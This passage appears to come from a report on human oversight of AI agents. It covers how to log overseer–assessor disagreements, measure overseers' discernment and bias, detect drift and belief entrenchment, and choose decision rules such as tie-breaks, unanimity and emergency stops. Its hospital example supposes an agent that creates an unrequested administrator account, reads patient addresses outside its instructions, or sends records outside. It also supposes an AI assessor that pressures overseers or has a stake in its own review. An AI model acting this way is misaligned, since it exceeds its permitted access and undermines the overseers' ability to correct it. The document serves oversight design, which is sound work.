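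Real users have shown the opposite bias to the hospital's overseer, who accepts too much advice. *Beyond AI advice* pooled ten datasets on people making decisions with AI advice. It reports that when the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its view in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Treating those averages as one person's rates gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. These people were about as bad as the overseer at telling right advice from wrong, but they rejected too much of it.

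The two measures respond to different remedies. Telling the overseer to be more sceptical changes c. If her d′ stays at 0.59 and she halves her false-alarm rate to 0.30, her hit rate falls to about 0.53, so she rejects nearly half of the good advice. To keep the hit rate at 0.80 with a false-alarm rate of 0.30, she would need a d′ of about 1.37. She is more likely to reach that level by opening the sources than by being told to take care.

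Ten planted cases are too few to estimate d′ precisely. The 95% interval around 0.59 runs from roughly −0.35 to 1.53, which includes zero, or no discernment. The evidence for a bias towards accepting is slightly stronger, since the interval for c runs from about −1.02 to −0.08 and excludes zero. Four times as many cases with the same rates would raise the lower end of the interval for d′ to just above zero, so a small team may have to pool its overseers' results.

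Rates of exactly 0 or 1 are also a problem because their z values are infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to each count of switches and one case to each total. But with this correction and so few cases, the colleague who always gives way would get a d′ of 0.45, although she cannot tell good advice from bad.

The reviewer should also separate wrong advice to continue from wrong advice to stop. The overseer's six mistakes would cause 54 units of harm if they all wrongly let an agent continue, but 6 if they all wrongly stopped one. The reviewer can apply the same measures to the AI assessor by counting how often it switches to the overseer's view when she is right and when she is wrong.

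### Having a model read the log

Reviewing logs takes time, so an organisation may want a model to do it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether a long account of earlier checks makes a model less careful. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations that had to meet several criteria. Half of the recommendations broke one criterion, and the models could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied the account of how the recommending AI had reached its answer, from no account to an eight-step description containing a false claim that the broken criterion had been verified.

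The models rejected 99.3% of the bad recommendations when they saw no account and all of them when they saw the most detailed one. But more detailed accounts also led them to reject more good recommendations. Each step up in detail raised the odds of a wrong rejection by about 44%, so the odds roughly tripled from the barest version to the fullest. In the worst-affected model, wrong rejections rose from 58% to 96%. The effect was concentrated in three models with public weights, while two Claude Opus models hardly changed.

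Poor labels caused some of the problem. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the models gave this as a reason for about 60% of their wrong rejections. Naming the restaurant removed that complaint and many of the wrong rejections, though the affected models still rejected more good work as the accounts grew longer. Each item in the hospital's log should therefore name the account or table it concerns. For example, "Read of patient addresses by the migration agent" is better than "unexpected read".

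Chen and colleagues did not test cases where someone had left out evidence, and such omissions are a more serious danger in a log. An organisation could still use a model to pick out entries for a person to read, after testing it on some logs with known faults and some sound ones. If it flags nearly every sound log, reviewers will soon ignore its flags.

### Drift in one direction

The log can reveal some habits even when the correct answers are unknown. Suppose that over 120 decisions, overseers' average probability that the agent is acting within its instructions rises from 0.62 in the first assessment to 0.74 in the final position. The individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.22.

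To see whether a rise of 0.12 could be chance, the reviewer divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of decisions. This gives a standard error of 0.22/√120, or about 0.02. The rise is six standard errors, so chance is a very poor explanation. (If the 120 decisions include many near-copies of the same incident, they count as fewer and the result is weaker.)

A well-calibrated reasoner may change her mind often, but her average change should be zero. If she expected new evidence to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already. For example, the hospital's overseer puts the probability that an agent is within its instructions at 0.60, and is about to check whether a change ticket exists. Tickets exist for 40% of agents within their instructions and 10% of those outside them, so her chance of finding one is 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.28. If she finds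 one, her estimate rises to 0.857. If she doesn't, it falls to 0.50. The weighted average of these two estimates is 0.28 × 0.857 + 0.72 × 0.50 = 0.60, which is where she started.

The rise to 0.74 therefore means that something is wrong, but the cause may not be pressure from the assessor. The overseers' first estimates may have been too low, for example because they see so many alarming cases that they start out too suspicious. In that case, the discussion is correcting them. The outcomes can help show which explanation is right. If about 89 of the 120 agents turn out to have been within their instructions, the final average of 0.74 was right and the first estimates were too low. If the number is closer to 74, the first estimates were right and the discussion made them worse. Some outcomes may be missing, however, because nobody may ever learn what a stopped agent would have done.

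The problem could also be in the log itself. If overseers record the tickets they find but not the searches that find nothing, every change logged after a search will be upward.

The reviewer can learn more by splitting each change into the part that the cited evidence supports and the remainder. When first estimates are too low, reassuring evidence turns up more often than overseers expect, so some of the drift appears in the supported part. The effect is small for any one item. If 74% of agents were within their instructions, an overseer who started at 0.60 and checked for a ticket would raise her estimate by 0.015 on average. A large drift in the unsupported part suggests pressure, though it could also come from an overseer who has realised, without saying so, that her first estimates are too low.

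An overseer should expect to move towards the assessor's probability when the assessor has seen a ticket that she hasn't, so such a move is not a fault in itself. Over many cases, these moves should still cancel out if her first estimates are sound, because the assessor will sometimes have found bad news. The test can therefore miss an overseer who always gives way. If she adopts the assessor's figure every time and its figures average 0.62 like hers, she shows no drift, although the planted cases would expose her.

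### First views that harden

An overseer or a model can also become more certain of whatever it thought at the start. High probabilities then rise and low ones fall, and the average may not move. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency belief entrenchment and proposes a measure of it. Like the drift test, the measure relies on what mathematicians call the martingale property, which means that nobody should be able to predict the direction of a good reasoner's next change from her present probability.

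For each case, the reviewer takes the first probability, *b*, and the change from it to the final one, Δ*b*. She then fits a straight line through all the cases:

> Δ*b* = *M* × *b* + constant

The slope, *M*, is the Martingale Score. It equals the sum of (Δ*b* − average Δ*b*) × (*b* − average *b*) over all cases, divided by the sum of (*b* − average *b*)². A good reasoner's score should be close to zero, and a positive score means entrenchment. If the score is 0.10, Δ*b* tends to be 0.06 higher for a case that starts at 0.90 than for one that starts at 0.30.

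He and colleagues calculated the score for six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, as they reasoned about forecasting questions, disputed opinions from a Reddit forum and whether a conference should accept a paper. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over a long answer. Telling a model to think critically made almost no difference overall. Having two copies of a model debate reduced entrenchment. DeepSeek R1 was the least entrenched model.

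On the forecasting questions, set-ups with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions. He and colleagues found no such relationship for the scientific papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable. They measured the models' beliefs indirectly, by having another model judge the reasoning and assign a probability. In the prompt they print, they ask this judge for its own view as an independent observer, so some of the entrenchment could be the judge's. They checked the judge's figures against those of two people on about 20 problems each and found correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. They did not test conversations between people and models, or models that receive new evidence from outside, so using the score on an oversight log would extend their work.

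Random error in first estimates biases that extension's score downward. Suppose an overseer's considered views vary from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.20, but her first estimates also contain random error with a standard deviation of 0.10, because she was rushed or distracted. If discussion removes this error, first estimates that were too high by chance fall and those that were too low rise, which lowers the score. An overseer with no entrenchment would score −0.20, and one whose real score was 0.10 would score −0.12. A reviewer would conclude that the second overseer was too ready to abandon her first view when she was in fact too attached to it.

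The AI assessor makes its first assessment in five separate runs, so the reviewer can partly solve this problem by using one run as *b* and measuring the change from a different run. The errors in the two runs are unrelated, so they no longer create a false link. In the example, an assessor with a real score of 0.10 would then have a measured score of about 0.08. Overseers give only one first estimate, so a negative score for a person is hard to interpret, and a positive score is probably an underestimate.

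The score also does not detect steady drift. If every overseer's probability rose by 0.12 regardless of her initial estimate, the constant would absorb the rise and the slope would be zero. The table shows each test's approximate result for four simple habits, ignoring noise.

| Habit | Planted cases | Average drift | Martingale Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | Switches mostly to right advice | None | Zero |
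| Always adopts the assessor's figure | Switches to right and wrong advice alike | None, if the two start with the same average | Usually negative |
| Moves towards "continue" whatever the evidence | Accepts wrong advice to continue and resists right advice to stop | Upwards | Zero |
| Hardens her first view | Rarely switches | Little or none | Positive |

To measure a model's tendency to cave in during a long argument, the reviewer also needs the turn of flip, which is the round in which the model first changes its position.

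### What European law requires

Three articles of the EU AI Act on high-risk AI systems bear on this kind of log. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on that output. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

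None of these duties applies yet to most high-risk systems, because the EU has postponed them. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery, they start on 2 August 2028, as the trade association Leaseurope reports.

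An agent that migrates a billing database is probably not a high-risk system under the Act. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 covers what the system did, not how its overseer reached her decision. A hospital could comply by recording that the agent created an account and that somebody approved it, without recording the 0.60 she started from. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it does not require anyone to measure it. The log of positions therefore goes further than these articles require. Six months may also be too short for the readings above, since it can take longer to learn whether an agent stayed within its instructions.

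### Logs kept for show

An overseer with a dozen cases waiting can fill in every field without checking anything. Huang and colleagues warn that verification can become ceremonial and that a complete checklist can hide a poor review. The software can catch some of this by recording when she opened the ticket and for how long, and by flagging a source check that took two seconds or a reason she has pasted into thirty cases. A planted ticket for the wrong account is a better test, because she can't pass it by leaving the page open.

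She can also game the log by entering a vague first estimate. If she always starts at 0.80, no final position will look like a large change, and the assessor can lead her to any position. First estimates that barely vary between cases are a warning sign, especially if the cases vary a lot.

A log can do harm even when everybody fills it in honestly, because overseers who know that someone will question their changes may stop making them. Suppose that after a year of reviews, the hospital repeats its test with 40 new disagreements, and the overseer now switches to right advice in 12 of 30 and to wrong advice in 2 of 10. Her manager sees that she accepts two wrong recommendations instead of six and calls the reviews a success. But she now rejects right advice 18 times instead of 6, and only 20 of her 40 final verdicts are right, down from 28. Her d′ is still 0.59, which means the reviews have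 made her reject advice more often without making her better at telling right advice from wrong.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Hunter and colleagues expect some people to over-correct after a drill. They also expect that others may switch to an outside AI that doesn't run drills, where the organisation would have no log. They recommend talking to staff after every drill and explaining its purpose. A hospital can also review unchanged positions as often as changed ones and avoid ranking overseers by how often they change their minds.

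## Reaching the decision from what was recorded

By 10:25, the hospital's log contains two first assessments, two final positions and one open question, but no decision. The organisation should choose its rule for reaching one before the case arrives, because an overseer who chooses after seeing the positions can pick whichever rule gives the answer she wants. It has five main options, some of which work together:

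1. Use the overseer's final position, counting only changes that the cited evidence supports.
2. Combine the two first assessments with a formula and ignore the discussion.
3. If the two first verdicts differ, let a second overseer decide without seeing either.
4. Let the agent continue only if every party approves.
5. Keep the agent stopped while an important question is open, provided the organisation can undo the stop.

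### What each rule decides at the hospital

The first rule stops the agent because the overseer's supported position is 0.86, below the 0.90 needed to continue. It would also stop the agent if she had given in and written 0.95 while citing only the ticket.

The second rule involves no conversation in which either party could give way. If both parties started from the same odds and hold separate evidence, the software can multiply their current odds together and divide by the starting odds. That gives odds of 1.5 × 20 ÷ 5 = 6, or a probability of 0.86 again. The formula fails when their evidence overlaps, because it counts the shared evidence twice. If the overseer had also found the ticket, her odds would have been 6 to 1, and the formula would have given 6 × 20 ÷ 5 = 24, or a probability of 0.96, which would have let the agent continue. The software should therefore compare the lists of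 evidence on the two forms before it uses the formula.

Under the third rule, the verdicts "stop" and "continue" send the case to a second overseer. She will stop the agent if she looks only at the access log and let it continue if she looks only at the ticket, so she should get all the evidence but neither verdict. She then reaches 0.86 and stops the agent. The fourth rule stops the agent because the overseer has not approved it, and the fifth because the IT department has not yet said when the ticket was filed.

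The rules lead to different decisions if the overseer gives in, or if the IT department confirms that the ticket came before the account, which raises the probability to 0.93.

| Rule | Sound exchange | Overseer gives way and writes 0.95 | Ticket came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final position as written | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| Final position, supported changes only | Stop | Stop | Continue |
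| First assessments combined | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Second overseer breaks the tie | Stop | Stop | Continue, if her file includes the answer |
| Everyone must approve, first verdicts | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Everyone must approve, final verdicts | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| Stop while a question is open | Stop for now | Stop for now | No longer applies |

Requiring everyone's approval does not protect against pressure if the rule applies to final verdicts and someone has already given way. Rules that use only the first assessments are safe from pressure, but they leave out whatever the parties learn later, and here they would block a legitimate migration. The hospital would do best to count supported final positions and keep the agent stopped while a question is open. It can reserve the second overseer for cases where the final verdicts still differ or there was no time for an exchange.

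### Letting a second person break the tie

The tie-break rule has the most evidence behind it. Under this rule, a person and an AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their verdict stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* calls this the hybrid confirmation tree and compares it with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides.

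For the comparison, the researchers reanalyzed ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgments by 1,229 people, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether a video was a deepfake or whether an offender would be rearrested. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI and worked out what the tie-break rule would have decided. They then compared these decisions with the answers of people who had seen the AI's advice.

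The tie-break rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when the researchers pooled them. In four of the ten the advantage was small or uncertain enough that it could be chance, so the pooled figure is more dependable than the clean sweep. Ties arose in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. (One passage gives the lower figure as 22%, but the cost table shows 20% for expert colonoscopists.)

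The tie-break rule was 10.4 points more accurate than people with AI advice when the AI was right, and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The rule was more accurate on average because the AI was right 77% of the time.

The difference arises after a disagreement. Advised people mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. Tie-breakers sided with the AI far more often, although they had not seen its answer. The last two rows of the table give discernment (d′) and bias (c), the measures used in reading the log, calculated as if the averages were one person's rates.

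| After a disagreement | Person with AI advice | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with the AI's answer when it is right | 34% | 71% |
| Ends with the AI's answer when it is wrong | 20% | 53% |
| d′ | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| c | +0.63 | −0.31 |

Tie-breakers were only slightly better than advised people at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The rule helped mostly by ending with the AI's answer more often, which works when the AI is usually right.

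For an overseer, the 11.9-point loss matters more than the 4.45-point gain, because oversight exists largely for the cases in which an AI is wrong, and those can be the most harmful. If the AI is right in 77 of 100 cases, the tie-break rule gains about 8 correct decisions and loses about 2.7. If each gain prevents 1 unit of harm by sparing a legitimate agent from a stop, and each loss causes 9 units by letting an agent continue outside its instructions, the rule prevents about 8 units of harm and causes about 25. It would avoid net harm only if wrongly continuing were at most 2.9 times as harmful as wrongly stopping.

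That is the worst case, since some of an assessor's mistakes will be wrong stops. The tie-break rule also caught more of the positive cases, such as cancers, in all ten datasets, which is encouraging if the result carries over to finding misbehaving agents. But the AIs in these datasets had no stake in the answer. An assessor that is itself under review, or that the agent has misled, could err mostly by choosing "continue".

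The reanalysis has other limits as a guide to oversight. The participants did not discuss the cases, so it cannot show whether the rule works better than a well-run discussion. It also compares people who judged the same cases, whereas the hospital's two parties have looked at different files. The tie-breakers did not know they were breaking a tie, but a colleague at the hospital would know from the request itself that somebody disagreed.

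The choice of tie-breaker makes a large difference. The researchers sorted people into low, middle and high performers in the five datasets where the same people judged with and without AI. Middle performers did 9.7 points better under the tie-break rule than with AI advice if a high performer broke the tie, but 3.3 points worse if a low performer did. The hospital should therefore have its most experienced overseer break ties. She would then also see only the contested cases.

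When the AI's advice came with explanations, the tie-break rule was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. Those three came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A tie-breaker who is close to guessing will reject many of the AI's correct answers.

### Working out the accuracy

*Beyond AI advice* gives a formula for each arrangement. Let *h* be each person's accuracy and *a* the AI's. As in the reading of the log, *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate.

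> Tie-break rule = *h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*
>
> AI as adviser = *h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *F*) + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *H*

Each formula adds the probabilities of three cases in which the final decision is right: the first person and the AI are both right, only the person is right and her answer becomes the decision, or only the AI is right and its answer becomes the decision. If each overseer is right 80% of the time and the AI assessor 85%, the tie-break rule gives 0.68 + 0.096 + 0.136 = 0.912.

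With the AI as adviser, the hospital overseer's hit rate of 0.80 and false-alarm rate of 0.60 on the planted cases give 0.68 + 0.048 + 0.136 = 0.864. The whole gap between this result and the tie-break rule's comes from the middle term, because the advised overseer abandons 60% of her right answers when the AI is wrong, while an independent colleague would get 80% of those cases right. To match the tie-break rule, she would have to cut her false-alarm rate to 0.20 while keeping her hit rate at 0.80.

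The rule needs a second overseer only when the first disagrees with the assessor. At these accuracies, they disagree in 29% of cases, or three or four of the dozen waiting at the hospital.

The figure of 0.912 assumes that everyone's errors are independent. A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), gives a version of the formula for errors that people and machines share. It measures the overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected from their accuracies and 1 when they always agree. The table uses a kappa of 0.3 between the first overseer and the AI, and 0.5 between the first overseer and each colleague.

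| Right decisions per 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Second overseer breaks ties | 912 | 843 |
| AI as adviser | 864 | 855 |
| Majority of three overseers | 896 | 824 |
| AI assessor alone | 850 | 850 |

With shared errors, the tie-break rule performs worse than both the advised overseer and the assessor alone. The first overseer and the AI are now both wrong in about 74 cases instead of 30, and since they agree, there is no tie to reveal the error. When only the AI is right, the second overseer supports it 40% of the time instead of 80%, because she tends to make the same mistake as her colleague.

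Berger and colleagues also applied the rule to six datasets, where it beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the machine alone was more accurate than the rule on all six. An organisation that trusted its assessor and cared only about average accuracy might therefore drop the overseers. The reasons to keep them are that somebody must answer for the decision, and that the assessor's past accuracy is a poor guide to cases where it has an interest in the outcome or an agent is deceiving it.

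### Requiring every party's approval

Suppose the overseer wrongly approves 20% of bad actions and the AI assessor 15%, and that they rightly approve 80% and 85% of good ones. If their errors are independent and both must approve, 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of bad actions pass. But the rule also blocks 32% of good actions, since only 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% pass.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common bad actions are and how much harm they do. The next table uses the 600 migrations from the start of the report, in which 500 agents stayed within their instructions and 100 did not. It assigns a loss of 9 units to wrongly continuing and 1 unit to wrongly stopping.

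| Rule | Bad actions that pass (of 100) | Good actions blocked (of 500) | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either may approve | 32 | 15 | 303 |
| Overseer alone | 20 | 100 | 280 |
| AI assessor alone | 15 | 75 | 210 |
| Both must approve | 3 | 160 | 187 |
| Second overseer breaks ties | 8.8 | 44 | 123 |

Unanimous approval does less harm than either party alone, but the tie-break rule does even less because it allows many good actions that one party wrongly rejected. Unanimous approval is better than the tie-break rule only when wrongly continuing does more than 20 times the harm of wrongly stopping. When the parties share errors, with the kappas used above, that threshold falls to about 7, so unanimous approval would be slightly better at the hospital's ratio of 9.

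Berger and colleagues point out that the effect of the tie-break rule depends on the probability threshold at which the AI's verdict becomes "yes". If the verdict is never "yes", both people must approve before anything goes ahead. If it is always "yes", either person's approval is enough. An organisation can choose a threshold between these extremes, and setting it at 0.90 rather than 0.50 makes the rule more cautious without adding anyone to the process.

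Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it appears. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) note in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a user sees the same verdicts from a panel that is unanimously wrong as from one that is unanimously right. Unanimous mistakes are more common when advisers share errors. A large panel can also mislead, because when advisers are independent and equally accurate, only the margin of votes affects the probability that the majority is right. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, an 8 to 6 majority among 14 is right with probability 0.845, the same as two advisers who agree.

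A rule that requires everyone's approval also concentrates pressure on whoever has not yet approved. The only overseer holding up the migration may face pressure from a head of IT, a project manager and a fluent assessor at once. The software should collect approvals privately and at the same time, and it should keep counting a refusal made in a first assessment until new evidence or a corrected error removes the reason for it.

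### When to show, withhold or act on the AI's assessment

An organisation can also let the AI's verdict take effect without human involvement, or have a person decide a case without seeing the verdict. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) developed a method for deciding how to handle each case.

The researchers first measured how often people are right after seeing each possible AI probability. They had 1,501 Americans each check 30 factual statements, with web search allowed. Each statement was shown with a calibrated probability from GPT-4o that it was true. The method then compares the person's accuracy with the AI's. When the AI gives 0.81, it is right 81% of the time, while people who saw 0.81 were right about 79% of the time, so the AI should decide those statements alone.

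People were less accurate than the AI when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and more accurate in between. When the AI gave a probability of 0.50, which favors neither answer, people were right 62% of the time. The researchers then tested five policies on new participants. The table also includes the accuracy of the AI alone.

| Policy | Right |
|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 68.9% |
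| People always see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People see one of three levels instead | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people see its probability for the rest | 74.9% |

The last two policies did not differ significantly, so seeing the AI's probability when it was unsure helped people very little. Showing three coarse levels worked as well as showing an exact figure. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave 0.50. Their main mistake was to trust their own information too much. Correcting that would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their underuse of the AI. Earlier research found the reverse in professional radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight, so an organisation cannot assume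 it knows which mistake its overseers make.

Agarwal and colleagues also used people's responses to GPT-4o to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right on 86.4% of the statements when it could search the web. They predicted that the best policy would leave 13.9% of statements to people but raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided every statement while seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

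Applying this approach directly to the hospital would be dangerous. The assessor's confidence is high, at 0.95, so the agent would continue. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) has a related rule that sends a case to a human only when the AI's confidence is below the human's expected accuracy. The agent would continue under that rule too, because 0.95 is above the overseer's 0.80. Neither rule would account for the out-of-scope read, which only the overseer had found.

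The fact-checking study also treats both kinds of error as equally bad and assumes a calibrated AI, which nobody should assume of a system under review. Its method can accommodate other goals, so an organisation could replace accuracy with expected harm and measure its own overseers' responses. In the meantime, three adjustments seem sensible:

- Act on a confident "stop" at once if the organisation can undo it, but have a person review every "continue" that could do serious harm.
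- Withhold the assessor's verdict until the overseer has recorded hers. After that, a coarse level such as "probably within instructions" may be all she needs.
- Never withhold the evidence. The AI in the study had only a number to offer, while the hospital's assessor has a change ticket.

### How much of the protocol a decision deserves

The hospital's log covers 20 minutes, from 10:05 to 10:25. At that rate, the dozen waiting cases would take four hours, so the organisation has to decide which ones should get the full protocol. The guide below is based on calculations of expected harm, not on trials.

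A further step is worth taking if it could change the decision and would prevent more loss than it causes. Asking about the ticket's date lowers the expected loss from 0.86 to 0.60, so it is worth doing if the delay adds less than 0.26 units of loss. If each day of a paused migration adds 0.05 units, the overseer can wait about five days for the answer.

The probability limits how much checking can reduce the expected loss. At 0.86, perfect information would save 0.86 units, the whole expected loss from stopping. At 0.99, it would save only 0.09 units, the expected loss from continuing. The overseer should therefore spend her time on cases near the threshold and on those with the most at stake. Since pressure or a shared mistake can also produce a figure of 0.99, the software should still put a random sample of the easy cases through every step.

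Pausing an agent can be as hard to undo as letting it continue. A pause often does little harm, but one halfway through a migration could leave some patients' records in the old database and some in the new one. The organisation needs to find out what state a pause would leave its systems in before it adopts a rule of pausing the agent while a question is open.

The overseer may also be able to restrict the agent instead of stopping it. At the hospital, she could disable the new administrator account and let the migration go on. Suppose this cuts the harm from wrongly continuing from 9 units to 3 without disrupting a legitimate migration. The threshold for continuing then falls from 0.90 to 0.75. At 0.86, letting the restricted agent continue has an expected harm of 0.43 units, half that of stopping it.

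| Situation | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm either way, easy to reverse | An agent renames temporary files | The overseer records a verdict and a reason. A random sample gets the full protocol. |
| Serious harm possible, harmless to pause | The agent creates an account nobody asked for | Pause the agent, run every step and keep it paused while a question is open. |
| The next action is irreversible | The agent is about to delete the old database | Run every step before the action and add a second overseer. Require everyone's approval if a wrong approval would be far worse than a delay. |
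| Stopping is also dangerous | An agent controls the ventilation in operating theatres | Restrict it or switch to manual control, then run every step. |
| Minutes or seconds to act | An agent is sending patient records to an outside address | Stop it first and deliberate afterwards. |

When there is time for only part of the protocol, the overseer should keep the independent first assessments and the source check. They take a few minutes and protect the evidence most likely to be lost in a rushed conversation. She can drop the later rounds of exchange first, then the second model.

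### Stopping first and deliberating afterwards

In an emergency, the overseer should not have to persuade anybody before she acts. If an agent is sending patient records to an outside address, more records leak with every minute of delay, and an assessor that argues well can do harm just by prolonging the discussion. The organisation should give her the authority to stop the agent on her own and tell her in advance that it will not penalise a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

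She should cut the agent's access by revoking its passwords and network connection, which preserves its logs and working memory as evidence for others to read. Shutting down the machine may erase that memory. For a system that nobody can safely switch off, such as the theatre ventilation, the organisation has to prepare and rehearse a switch to manual control beforehand.

The protocol then starts over to decide whether to restart the agent. The overseer writes down what she saw and why she stopped the agent before she reads any AI assessment, and the assessor works in a fresh context that does not mention the stop. Because she has already committed herself by stopping the agent, a colleague should make the decision, using the same threshold of 0.90 if the possible harms are unchanged.

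The organisation should also set a deadline for that decision, such as the end of the next working day. If no decision is made by then, the agent stays off and the case goes to a named senior colleague, so that a legitimate migration doesn't stay stopped just because everyone is busy.
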